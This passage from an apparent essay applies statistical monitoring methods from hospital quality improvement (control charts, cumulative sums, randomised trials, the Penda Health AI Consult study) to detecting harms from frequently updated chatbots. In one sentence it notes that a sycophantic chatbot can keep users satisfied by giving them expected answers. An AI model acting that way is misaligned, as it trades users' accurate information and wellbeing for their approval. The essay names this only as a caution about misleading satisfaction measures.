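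In groups of that size, the company would expect 1,612 cases among non-users and 1,773 among users. Chance typically shifts the difference between the groups by about 58 cases, and the expected difference of 161 is 2.8 times that. With groups of 3,000, the company would expect 60 cases and 66, a difference of only 6, while chance typically shifts the difference by 11. A study of that size would miss the rise more than nine times in ten.

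Halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of people the study needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. To detect an increase from 2.0% to 2.1%, the company would need about 315,000 people per group, even though that increase would mean 100,000 extra people seeking treatment each year.

A company with 100 million users can easily find 80,600 to study. It is much less likely to know which of them sought treatment for anxiety, because that information is in their medical records, not the company's logs. It could find out through a survey if enough of them answered and the anxious ones were no less likely to reply.

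Individual reports cannot replace the study. Of the 2.2 million users who seek treatment in a year, 2 million would have done so anyway, so the odds are ten to one that the chatbot was not the cause in any given case. If one in 1,000 of them wrote to the company, it would receive 2,200 messages instead of 2,000. But the company would not know the 2,000 figure, because it has no record of the same year without the chatbot. A newspaper article about chatbots and anxiety could also double the number of messages without any increase in cases.

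The company therefore needs a comparison group, and what it can learn depends on which group it chooses. If it keeps 80,600 randomly chosen users on the old version, it can compare the two versions fairly. But if both versions make people equally anxious, it will see no difference and miss the harm. If it compares users with people who never signed up, it may find a difference that existed before anyone used the chatbot, because anxious people may be more likely to seek companionship from one. Studying more people would not correct for that earlier difference and would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer.

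With a staged release, the company can do better by choosing at random who gets the chatbot first and comparing them with the people still waiting. But the comparison ends when the waiting group gets access. If that happens after two months, each group will have had only a sixth of the cases expected in a year, so the company will need about 490,000 people in each group, even if the chatbot affects its users from the first day.

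### A harm that takes two years to appear

Suppose instead that the first version has a feature that injures people 24 months after they use it, and every later version keeps the feature. If the company releases a new version every two months, it ships twelve more before the first injuries appear.

By then, 100 million people have used the feature for two years. If each year of use eventually injures one user in 10,000, those two years will cause about 20,000 injuries, even if the feature is removed that same day. Keeping it in use during another six months of investigation would add about 5,000.

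The length of the release cycle does not affect this calculation, because exposure is the number of users multiplied by the delay. If a company shipped every month, the same 20,000 injuries would accumulate over 24 further versions.

Short cycles make it harder to tell which version caused an injury. Real delays vary, so suppose the injury appears between 18 and 30 months after use. A person who falls ill 30 months after the first release could have been harmed at any time in the first twelve months, when the company released six versions. Most users will have had all six, because the company updated everyone automatically. To separate the versions' effects, the company would need people who had used some versions and not others, preferably assigned at random, and it would have to keep track of people who had stopped using the product.

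Orthopaedic surgeons have a similar problem, since a hip implant may fail years after the operation. An analyst who records only whether each implant survived its first year has to wait a year for each patient's result. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues, 2022) describes a chart designed for the Dutch Arthroplasty Register that uses each failure as soon as it happens, as well as the time other patients have gone without one. The chart compares the failures so far with the number expected from the age of each implant and other risk factors, and estimates from the data how far the failure rate has risen. With earlier charts of this type, the analyst had to guess the size of the rise beforehand, and a wrong guess could delay detection considerably.

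A chart like this removes the delay of waiting for a fixed date, but not the 24 months in which there are no injuries to plot. To save that time, the company needs an earlier sign that predicts the injury. For the trainee programmer who lets an AI assistant write all her code, this might be her results on a monthly exercise without the assistant, which might show her falling behind after three months. However, the company can only know which sign to look for if somebody has already thought of the harm.

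### Control charts

When a company can read a measure every day, such as the share of conversations that users flag as harmful, the difficulty is telling a real change from ordinary variation. The standard tool is the control chart, which plots the measure over time between two limits. These limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the average (Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen, 2018, *Sense and sensibility*). If the process is stable and its values follow a normal curve, each point has a probability of 0.0027 of falling outside the limits, or about one false alarm in 370 points.

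With one point a day, the chart gives about one false alarm a year. When the true level suddenly shifts by three standard deviations, the chart gives an alarm after two days on average. If the shift is only one standard deviation, the average wait is 44 days, which is most of a version's two-month life.

Analysts can find smaller shifts sooner by adding rules, such as the common one that treats eight successive points on the same side of the average as a signal, but this also produces more false alarms. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen simulated thousands of series and found that applying more tests or lengthening the series made an alarm weaker evidence of a real shift, and the absence of an alarm stronger evidence that nothing had changed. They cautioned that their simulations used sudden, lasting shifts, whereas slow trends and waves were more common in their own hospital work on infections and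 drug use.

A company that recalculates the average whenever it ships a new version is especially likely to miss slow trends. If each version is worse than the last by 0.3 standard deviations, no single step is likely to trigger an alarm, but after twelve steps the measure has worsened by 3.6 standard deviations. The company would see this if it kept the original baseline on the chart.

Ordinary charts also work badly when events are rare. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter, uses records of 2,193 births, in which 16 babies had signs of oxygen shortage. In a plot of cases per fortnight, more than half the points are zero. The median is therefore zero, and so is the lower limit, so no fortnight's count can be low enough to signal an improvement. Combining fortnights into quarters would give usable counts but slow detection. *Multivariate Time-Between-Events Monitoring* (2019)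 points out that any method that adds up events over a fixed period causes this delay, because the analyst has to wait for the period to end.

The alternative is to plot the gaps between events. In a G chart, each point is the number of births between one case and the next. If the average gap is x̄, the limits are x̄ ± 3√(x̄(x̄ + 1)). For these births the upper limit was about 518, so 518 successive births without a case would show that care had improved. A T chart plots the time between cases instead. A chatbot company should usually count the conversations between cases, because when its user base doubles, cases come twice as often even if the chatbot is no more dangerous.

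These charts are better at confirming improvement than at detecting deterioration. The G chart's lower limit is below zero, so no gap is short enough to cross it, and the chapter recommends pairing the chart with an ordinary one to catch deterioration. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes T charts with a lower limit designed to detect it. But a single short gap is weak evidence. If cases normally arrive at random about every six days, and the company accepts one false alarm per 370 gaps, it can react only when two cases arrive within about 23 minutes of each other. Adding several successive gaps together makes the chart more sensitive, and cumulative sums extend this idea.

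### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence that things have got worse. After each patient or user, the analyst updates it by the rule

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

and investigates when Cₜ passes a threshold, h. The weight Wₜ depends on two rates that the analyst chooses: the normal rate of harm, c₀, and the lowest rate that would be unacceptable, c₁. A harmful outcome adds log(c₁/c₀), which is positive. A good outcome adds log((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)), which is slightly negative. Each weight measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the outcome than the normal rate does.

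The max(0, …) keeps the CUSUM score from falling below zero. Without it, a long good period could hide a later bad one. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness in a simpler chart that surgeons use, which adds up observed minus expected complications. On that chart, a surgeon who had just had an excellent year could have a run of complications before her total looked bad.

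Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tested the method on low Apgar scores at Southmead Hospital in Bristol. A low score is a sign that a newborn is in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers, the rate had been 0.60%, and they set the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds. Each low score adds about 0.40 to the running total and every other birth subtracts about 0.003, so about 134 births without a low score cancel one low score. With a threshold of 1, three low scores within about 70 births trigger an alarm.

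They then replayed the births of 2005 in order. For first-time mothers, the alarm went off at the 755th birth and, after a reset, again at the 1,387th. All the births they monitored that year produced 27 low scores, about ten more than expected from the old rate. Sibanda and Sibanda argue that an alarm at the time might have prevented some of them. But an alarm only starts an investigation, which begins with checking the data for errors.

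Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against delay. The hospital had just under 2,000 eligible births to first-time mothers in 2005, so we can convert the simulated averages into rough waiting times.

| Threshold | False alarm, if nothing has changed | Detection, if the rate has risen by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Every 1,730 births (about 11 months) | After 710 births (about 4 months) |
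| 1.5 | Every 4,420 births (over 2 years) | After 1,300 births (about 8 months) |

Sibanda and Sibanda preferred the lower threshold because they thought missing a deterioration was worse than investigating a false alarm. A chatbot company would also have to decide which error is worse, and it has a financial reason to prefer fewer alarms.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) sets the threshold by simulation. The analyst generates many sequences of outcomes at the normal rate, notes the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that only, say, 5% of those scores exceed. The paper's aim was to speed up hospital monitoring in Germany, where annual reviews meant that up to a year and a half could pass between a harmful event and any intervention. However, most of the simulated charts had little power. A CUSUM uses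 data efficiently, but small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, had too few cases and usually got no alarm within the year even when care had worsened.

It also needs a reliable normal rate. Southmead could calculate one from four years of earlier births. A company with a new kind of product has no record of how often such products normally cause harm. If it treats the first months after release as normal, it will measure change from a level that may already be harmful.

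### Watching hundreds of measures

A company that doesn't know which harm to expect will want to watch many measures at once. Suppose it has 300 daily control charts, covering different topics, countries and age groups. If each point has a 0.0027 chance of being a false alarm, the company should expect 0.8 false alarms a day, or nearly 300 a year, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

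Wider limits could reduce false alarms across all 300 charts to about one a year. If the charts are independent, the limits would have to lie about 4.4 standard deviations from the average. A shift of three standard deviations in one measure would then take about 13 days to detect, compared with two days for a single chart with ordinary limits.

Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. For instance, a company might accept that one alarm in ten will be false in order to find real problems sooner. *Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* used this approach on British implant records, but concluded that monitoring hundreds of components and combinations in real time would need more sophisticated methods.

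Fewer, broader measures can miss some harms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. They want developers to monitor medical AI with tests whose error rates are known in advance, and cite a review which found that only 9% of AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after release. For the predictive tools they discuss, the correct answers that monitoring depends on are often late, expensive or never available. Chatbots are harder to monitor, because many of their conversations have no correct answer to check against.

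### When correction makes things worse

Everything so far concerns finding the harm. A company can also react to things that are not there. W. Edwards Deming, whose cycle became the model for hospital improvement, demonstrated the danger with a funnel. Someone drops marbles through it at a target on the floor, and they scatter around the point below the funnel. Reshef, in *The Funnel Experiment*, sets out four rules for aiming it:

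1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. After each drop, move the funnel from where it is by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction.
3. Do the same, but measure the move from the target.
4. Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed.

Moving the funnel after each miss to compensate for the error doubles the variance of where the marbles land. Let eₖ be the random scatter of marble k. The move cancels the funnel's previous offset and replaces it with −eₖ, so the next marble lands at eₖ₊₁ − eₖ. The two errors are independent and each has variance σ², so the result has variance 2σ². In a run of 15 drops that Deming published, the marbles landed at most 5 units from the target when nobody touched the funnel, and up to 10 units away when someone moved it after each drop.

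Under the third rule, the marbles swing from side to side more and more widely. Under the fourth, they wander away for good, because each one is aimed at the spot where the last one landed. A company follows something like the fourth rule if it approves each version for being about as safe as the previous one and never compares any version with a fixed standard.

Deming called such adjustments tampering. Suppose complaints about the chatbot vary randomly from week to week around a steady level. The company makes the chatbot more cautious after a bad week and less cautious again after a good one. Its behaviour now varies more than if the company had left it alone. But staff will probably believe the corrections work. After a week among the worst 5%, the next week will be better at least 95% of the time even if they change nothing, because such bad weeks are unusual. A control chart protects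 against this mistake by giving staff a reason not to react to most bad weeks.

A stable process may still not be good enough. If a chatbot harmed the same unacceptable number of people every week, Deming would advise changing the design fundamentally instead of reacting to each week's figure. The funnel experiment also doesn't justify ignoring a single death in which the chatbot clearly played a part, because the company has then learned about a cause that it can investigate without waiting for the weekly numbers to change.

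### When the target really is moving

The funnel experiment assumes that the process would stay on target if nobody adjusted it. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that this is seldom true in industries with continuous processes, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. If the process drifts, like a funnel slowly sliding across the table, someone has to keep adjusting it to hold it on target.

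*Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013), a summary of work by the statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño, describes drift as the normal condition of processes that people build. The remedy is to correct only part of each miss. The right fraction depends on how much of the movement is lasting drift and how much is passing noise. It is zero if all the movement is noise, as in Deming's first rule, and one if all of it is drift, as in the second rule. Most real processes lie in between, and a cautious correction does little harm if the process turns out to be stable. Correcting a fifth of each miss then raises the variance by only 11%, compared with 100% for correcting all of it.

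A small sample can hide drift. Chen and Elsayed, in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, studied the thickness of a layer in computer chips from a Taiwanese factory. In a sample of 30 measurements, successive values seemed unrelated, so an engineer following Deming's advice not to adjust a stable process would have left the machine alone. But the full set of 175 measurements clearly showed the average shifting in small steps. Chen and Elsayed estimated that well-chosen adjustments could remove almost half the variance.

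Chatbots probably drift too. Their users change, people share new ways of getting round the safeguards, and the facts a model learned in training go out of date. This gives developers a good reason to keep adjusting a released system, provided they have a fixed target and a measure that responds quickly. But we can't learn from the sliding funnel or the chip factory how to adjust a system using a result that arrives 24 months late, after developers have released twelve newer versions.

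### Which harms a faster cycle helps with

The times below are for the invented release.

| Kind of harm | Signal the company needs | Time to detection | Does a faster cycle help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and immediate | A jump in a daily measure | About 2 days for a shift of three standard deviations, 44 days for a shift of one | Yes, if staff ignore ordinary variation |
| Gradual drift in a quick measure | A lasting departure from a fixed baseline | Weeks or months, depending on the size of the drift | Yes, with partial corrections |
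| Rare but distinctive | A few cases that someone recognises and reports | Hours at 100 million users, about two months at 150,000 | It speeds up the repair, but a shorter pilot sees fewer cases |
| Diffuse | A difference between randomly chosen groups in an outcome the company measures | A year with 80,600 people per group, two months with 490,000 | No, because shorter comparisons need more people |
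| Slow | Cases linked to records of past use, or an early sign that predicts them | At least 24 months without an early sign | No, the exposure is the same and there are more versions to tell apart |
| Slow and diffuse | Randomly chosen groups that stay separate for years | About three years: the 24-month delay and a year of counting cases | No, and frequent updates for everyone destroy the comparison |

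## Reviews and trials of improvement cycles in hospitals

Sample sizes and alarm limits help only if someone collects the data, studies them and acts on the result. Hospital teams often skip one of these steps, even in projects they choose to publish.

### How teams run the cycles

Knudsen and colleagues reviewed 120 health care projects, published in 2015 and 2016, that used PDSA cycles. Teams reported an improvement in 118 (98%) of the projects, but only 32 (27%) had set a numerical aim in advance and reached it. Of the other teams that reported an improvement, 18 had missed their numerical aim and 68 had not set one. A team without a numerical aim can call its work a success if any of its measures gets better.

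Publication bias probably explains part of the 98%. Projects that changed nothing are harder to publish, and busy nurses and doctors have little reason to write them up. But if only half of all projects had brought an improvement, the successful ones would have to be 59 times as likely to be published as the others to produce 118 successes and two failures. The 98% more likely reflects a combination of publication bias, loose aims and care that was already getting better.

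Few teams followed the method closely. According to Knudsen and colleagues, a 2013 review found that only 2 of 73 published projects did so. In their own sample, they checked the 72 projects that described their cycles well enough to judge for four features: cycles that built on one another, regular data, a first test on a small scale, and a stated reason for expecting the change to work. Their criteria were lenient, since three measurements at regular intervals counted as regular data and any trial on less than a whole department counted as small. Even so, only ten teams (14%) had tested on a small scale, which helps to explain why just three had all four features. None of the 72 had planned to test its change under different conditions, such as at night with temporary staff.

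Knudsen and colleagues acknowledge that poorly documented work may still have been done well. A nurse who tried a form on two patients before launching it may have thought this too trivial to mention in an article. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) largely avoided both problems by using working records. A programme in north-west London had supported 39 improvement teams, which logged 421 cycles online as they carried them out, whether or not anyone later published the results.

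| Feature | Published projects, 2015–16 | London teams' working records |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles built on one another | 79% | 55% |
| Small-scale testing | 14% | 30% |
| Regular data | 67% | 45% |
| Stated reason (projects) or explicit prediction (London) | 36% | 12% |
| All the features assessed | 4% | 2% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because their criteria differ and the first counts whole projects, while the second counts single cycles or, for small-scale testing and regular data, series of linked cycles. Still, the working records give no sign that teams follow the method much better than their articles suggest. In 46 of the 299 cycles with every step filled in, the team had not written the Study step in the past tense, so the team may have described a study it never carried out.

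Later London teams used the method better than earlier ones. Between the first and third rounds of projects, the share of cycles containing a prediction rose from zero to 17.5%, and the share belonging to a linked series rose from zero to 60%. The support staff began with two days of mostly lectures, assuming, as one of them said, that "you teach people and they use the method". Later they spread the training over the life of each project, used examples from earlier teams and gave more practical help. But they also began to require applicants to commit to the method, so some of the improvement may have come from choosing keener teams.

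Reed and Card blame hospitals for the poor record, not the method. Managers treat the cycle as simple and leave it to front-line staff who have little training or authority. Evaluators of another British programme had judged some problems "too big and hairy" for small tests by local teams. Reed and Card reply that the method suits problems of any size if the organisation invests enough in using it.

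They may be right, but teams have run so few faithful cycles that these reviews cannot show whether faithful cycles work better than careless ones. The defence also offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on such loops for safety. Hospital teams skip the Study step partly because other priorities compete for their time, and an AI company racing its rivals is tempted to skip it for the same reason.

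### Results before and after

Even a team that follows every step can be misled if it only compares results before and after a change. The surgical safety checklist is an example. It has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges, that staff go through aloud before, during and after an operation. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported results from eight hospitals around the world that had introduced it. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

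Almost all of Ontario's hospitals then adopted checklists. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital began using one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The result was compatible with a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a reduction close to the halving seen in the first eight hospitals.

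Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's death rate was already less than half the starting rate in the earlier study, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had joined a research project and received help, while many in Ontario were responding to a provincial policy. Staff can also tick a box without having the conversation it is meant to record. Neither study had a comparison group, so the first may have overstated the benefit and the second may have missed a modest one.

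The Michigan Keystone project is the strongest success in this field. Many intensive care patients have a catheter in a large vein, and the catheter can let bacteria into the blood. The project asked staff to take five precautions that American health authorities already recommended: wash their hands, use full sterile barriers when inserting the catheter, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed. Staff used a checklist, and colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step unless it was an emergency. Each team received its infection count every month and its infection rate every quarter.

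*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) covered 103 intensive care units. The median rate of these infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to zero within three months, and was still zero at 18 months. After adjustment for hospital size and type, the infection rate was 66% lower at the end than at the start.

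Data from a single unit could not have established this. A typical unit had about 511 catheter-days in a quarter and, at the old median rate, would have averaged 1.4 infections, so about one quarter in four would have been free of infections even if nothing had changed. Michigan could combine the units' data because they all used the same national definition of an infection. The people who counted the infections were independent of the staff trying to prevent them. Pronovost and colleagues noted that most other patient safety problems had no such counting system.

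The study had serious gaps. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had started it immediately. The researchers could not assign the programme at random, because every unit wanted it and wanted to choose when to start. They also did not monitor whether staff followed the precautions. However, the fall was larger among the 53 units with continuous records from the start.

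*Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that later studies with comparison groups suggest the effect was real. One found that deaths in hospital fell at 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In another, researchers randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme, and infections in those hospitals fell faster than the general trend.

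### When everyone is improving

Between 2009 and 2011, England tried to repeat Michigan's success in a programme called Matching Michigan. Almost all of the country's intensive care units took part. They joined in four groups, one after another, so the units still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

Bion, Richardson and colleagues reported in *‘Matching Michigan’* that infections in adult units fell during the programme from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.48, close to Michigan's final average of 1.4. But the fall did not speed up after staff were trained, and units waiting to join improved as quickly as those that had joined. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did nothing to prevent, fell in parallel.

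Matching Michigan added little detectable improvement, probably because English hospitals had already been working on the problem for years. The government had required them to report some bloodstream infections since 2001 and had promoted similar catheter precautions since 2007, so many units had already heard of what the programme asked them to do. The units waiting to join were also receiving much of the same intervention, which made them an imperfect comparison group. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the precautions work.

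Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units and interviewed 98 of their staff. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one had transformed its practices in response to the programme, five had strengthened work already under way, and 11 had changed little. In Michigan, a university and the state hospital association had led the work, and the units were in regular contact. In England, a government agency led it, and many staff regarded it as another order from above. Some suspected that the agency would use their infection figures against them.

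The English figures were also less reliable than Michigan's because each unit chose how to collect its data. Units differed widely in how often they tested patients' blood for bacteria, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. Exposing this weakness may have been the programme's most lasting benefit. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* recounts how specialists responded by setting up a standard national surveillance system. An AI company would have the same problem if it compared reports of harm across countries where users had different ways to complain.

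A broader British programme also did little better than the general trend. The Safer Patients Initiative aimed to make front-line care more reliable and to change how hospitals thought about safety. Its first phase ran for 18 months in four hospitals. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (2011), the independent evaluators linked the programme to better monitoring of vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, but not to improvement in any other type of clinical process they studied.

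In the second phase, even that advantage disappeared. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), published by the charity behind the programme, compares nine participating hospitals with nine similar ones. Monitoring of vital signs improved markedly and about equally in both groups. The only significant difference in staff attitude changes favoured the hospitals outside the programme. Many aspects of care were already good at the start, which again left little room for improvement. AHRQ PSNet's *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (2011), a summary on a US government website, reports little added benefit on key safety outcomes.

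A hospital in the programme that looked only at its own charts would have had good reason to think its efforts had worked. It had spent two years trying to get its nurses to check patients more reliably, and they were now doing so.

### What randomisation revealed

Comparison hospitals can differ from participating ones in ways that nobody has measured. Random assignment largely solves this, because chance decides who gets the change.

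In Camden, New Jersey, a local health coalition identified patients who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. After they went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them and helped with medicines, appointments and social services. This approach became known as hotspotting, and early reports of falling costs made it famous.

Amy Finkelstein and colleagues then randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care, and published the results in 2020. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the programme and 61.7% of those in usual care were back in hospital. Admissions fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a before-and-after comparison of only the patients in the programme would have wrongly credited it with a cut of 38 percentage points.

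The reason is regression to the mean. The coalition enrolled people while they were in hospital, after at least one earlier admission. Many were at their worst, so their next six months were likely to be better whatever anyone did. The same effect makes corrections seem to work after an unusually bad week of complaints.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it identifies users whose conversations suggest a mental health crisis, changes how its chatbot responds to them, and finds a month later that far fewer of them are in crisis. Many crises pass within a month, so the company would need a comparison group to tell whether the change helped. If withholding the change seemed unethical, it could randomly assign users to two versions that it had good reason to think were safe.

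*Can patient involvement improve patient safety?* describes a trial of a loop that is more like an AI company's feedback button. Researchers randomly assigned 33 wards in five British hospitals to carry on as usual or to collect patients' views on safety. Patients filled in a questionnaire and could report specific worries or good experiences. Ward staff then met to discuss the answers and plan improvements.

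Every ward stayed in the trial and 86% of patients took part, but the researchers found no significant effect on any outcome after six or twelve months. Harms the wards were directly responsible for fell somewhat more on the wards with the feedback, but the difference could be due to chance. The wards that followed the programme most closely improved most, though they may have been better run to begin with. With only 33 wards, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large volume of feedback as evidence that people are safer.

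### Fast loops with random assignment

In 2019, Leora Horwitz and colleagues reported that NYU Langone, a large health system in New York, had completed ten randomised improvement projects in a year. The projects tested changes to ordinary services and used data that the health system already collected. They showed that randomised trials need not be slow and expensive, though their reputation for being so is one reason improvement teams avoid them.

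One test showed that telephoning patients who had recently left hospital did not prevent readmissions, although staff had hoped it would. Other changes worked. New wording in a computer prompt led doctors to prescribe more medicines to help patients stop smoking, and changing a few sentences in a telephone script made the calls shorter and persuaded more people to book an annual check-up.

These tests were as fast as a PDSA cycle and also had a fair comparison group. They were fast because the outcomes occurred within days or weeks and appeared in the health system's own records. An AI developer can run such tests even more easily by giving different users different versions of a model, but the tests will be fast only for outcomes that appear just as quickly.

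### An AI adviser in Nairobi

In 2025 Penda Health, which operates primary care clinics in Nairobi, ran a randomized study of an AI system called AI Consult in routine care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officers' notes during each visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge the red pop-up, but they made every final decision.

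Penda had already audited 100 cases from an earlier version of the system and found no unsafe advice. By the rule of three, the true rate of unsafe advice could still have been as high as about 3 in 100. Continuing with a trial was reasonable, but the audit would have been weak grounds for relying on the system without further checks.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that followed. At each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians access to AI Consult. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not, and the researchers could analyse nearly 40,000 of their patient visits between late January and mid-April. The system also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could see which warnings they would have received.

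This comparison showed almost immediately that the system was making hardly any difference, with 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ending with an unresolved red warning. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that warnings often arrived too late. The system slowed down when many people used it at once, which tests before the launch had not shown. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning then fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

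108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the AI. After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, which could have been due to chance. The repairs and coaching probably helped, but both estimates are uncertain, so chance may explain some of the difference between them.

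When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict on whether it contained an error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model also rated the visits, and by its ratings AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 21.5%, compared with 13% by the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people work to satisfy it, might explain the larger figure. The clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one language model, and then another language model rated the visits. A developer that uses a model to grade corrections made with the help of a similar model could overestimate its success in the same way.

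Patients' health was harder to assess. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain this difference. By the sample size formula used earlier for anxiety, a study would need about 24,400 patients in each group to detect it reliably, and more because each clinician treated many patients, but fewer than 8,000 in each group answered the call.

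In the same study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation. The patients may have been content because they got the pills they expected. Satisfaction can therefore be a misleading guide to the quality of care. A sycophantic chatbot can likewise keep its users satisfied by giving them the answers they expect.

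Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Reviewers found no case of harm caused by the AI's advice, but in three cases in the AI group, the AI had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One patient in each group died, and the system had produced red warnings about both. The clinician treating the patient in the group without access could not see the warnings. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen. That death happened during the first month, when warnings did not appear reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

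The absence of harmful advice is encouraging, but there were only about 20,600 visits in the AI group. Even if staff had reported every case, by the rule of three harm could still occur in up to 1 visit in 6,900, or about 58 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The true limit is higher, because a case was counted only if someone noticed the harm, suspected a problem with the care and reported it.

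An eleven-week study also could not show how the tool affects clinicians' skills over several years. The share of visits in which the clinician's first entry triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and did not fall in the other group, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. But they were still using the tool, and most had trained without it. A clinical officer who has had AI Consult since her first day might never learn to spot the mistakes it flags. To find out, Penda would have to follow clinicians for years and sometimes test them without the tool.

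The median visit was also longer in the AI group, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. Longer visits may make other patients wait longer, and ratings of the notes would not reveal harm to a patient who left because of the wait.

### What the successes had in common

Keystone, the clearest success, began with three advantages. Everyone agreed that catheter infections were harmful, staff could count them every month, and research had already identified precautions that prevented them. Its main achievement was getting staff to take those precautions reliably.

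The other programmes lacked at least one of these advantages. Camden had a serious problem and a quick measure, but no proven remedy. The wards that collected patients' views were looking for many different harms, and staff had to devise a remedy for each. Even when a programme has all three advantages, it can be hard to show that it added anything. This happened in England, where the programme promoted precautions that hospitals were already adopting.

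The Nairobi study had a known problem and a quick way to measure it, and the trial tested an unproven remedy. Of the studies here, it is the best example for AI developers, because they will often have to correct faults that have no proven solution. The approach worked because errors were common enough for a few thousand ratings to reveal a difference, and doctors could recognise an error from the notes.

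Some harms from chatbots have these features. If a chatbot gives parents the wrong dose of a common medicine, a pharmacist can check its answers the same day, and the developer can test a corrected version on the same questions. Loneliness, by contrast, may take months to develop, the developer's records do not measure it directly, and nobody knows which change to a chatbot would reliably prevent it.

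Of the difficult features, rarity was the easiest to overcome. Most Michigan units had too few infections to learn much alone, but they all counted the same thing, so together they had enough. None of these studies shows similar success with slow harm. Keystone's main study followed units for 18 months, the Camden trial measured readmissions over six months, and Penda's study ended after eleven weeks. All of them also started with a harm that somebody had already recognised. To find harms that nobody has thought to count, hospitals and regulators rely on separate systems for monitoring patients, drugs and devices.

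## Monitoring of patients, drugs and devices for harm

Some of these systems depend on passive reporting, in which a hospital or regulator learns of harm only when someone chooses to report it. Others use active surveillance, in which staff search records for harm on a fixed schedule. Researchers have used both methods on the same patients, so we know roughly how much harm each misses.

### What staff report and what the records show

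*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm among 795 adults who stayed in three American hospitals in October 2004. The first was each hospital's voluntary reporting system for staff. The second was a computer search of the codes that hospitals enter when a patient leaves, using a government list of codes that suggest harm. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses or pharmacists read each patient's record for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or a dose of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether care injured the patient, and a doctor checks their conclusion.

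The three methods together found 393 harms. At one hospital, a local team also reviewed everything on file about each patient, which gave the researchers a standard for judging the methods.

| Method | Harms found at the three hospitals | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Search of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

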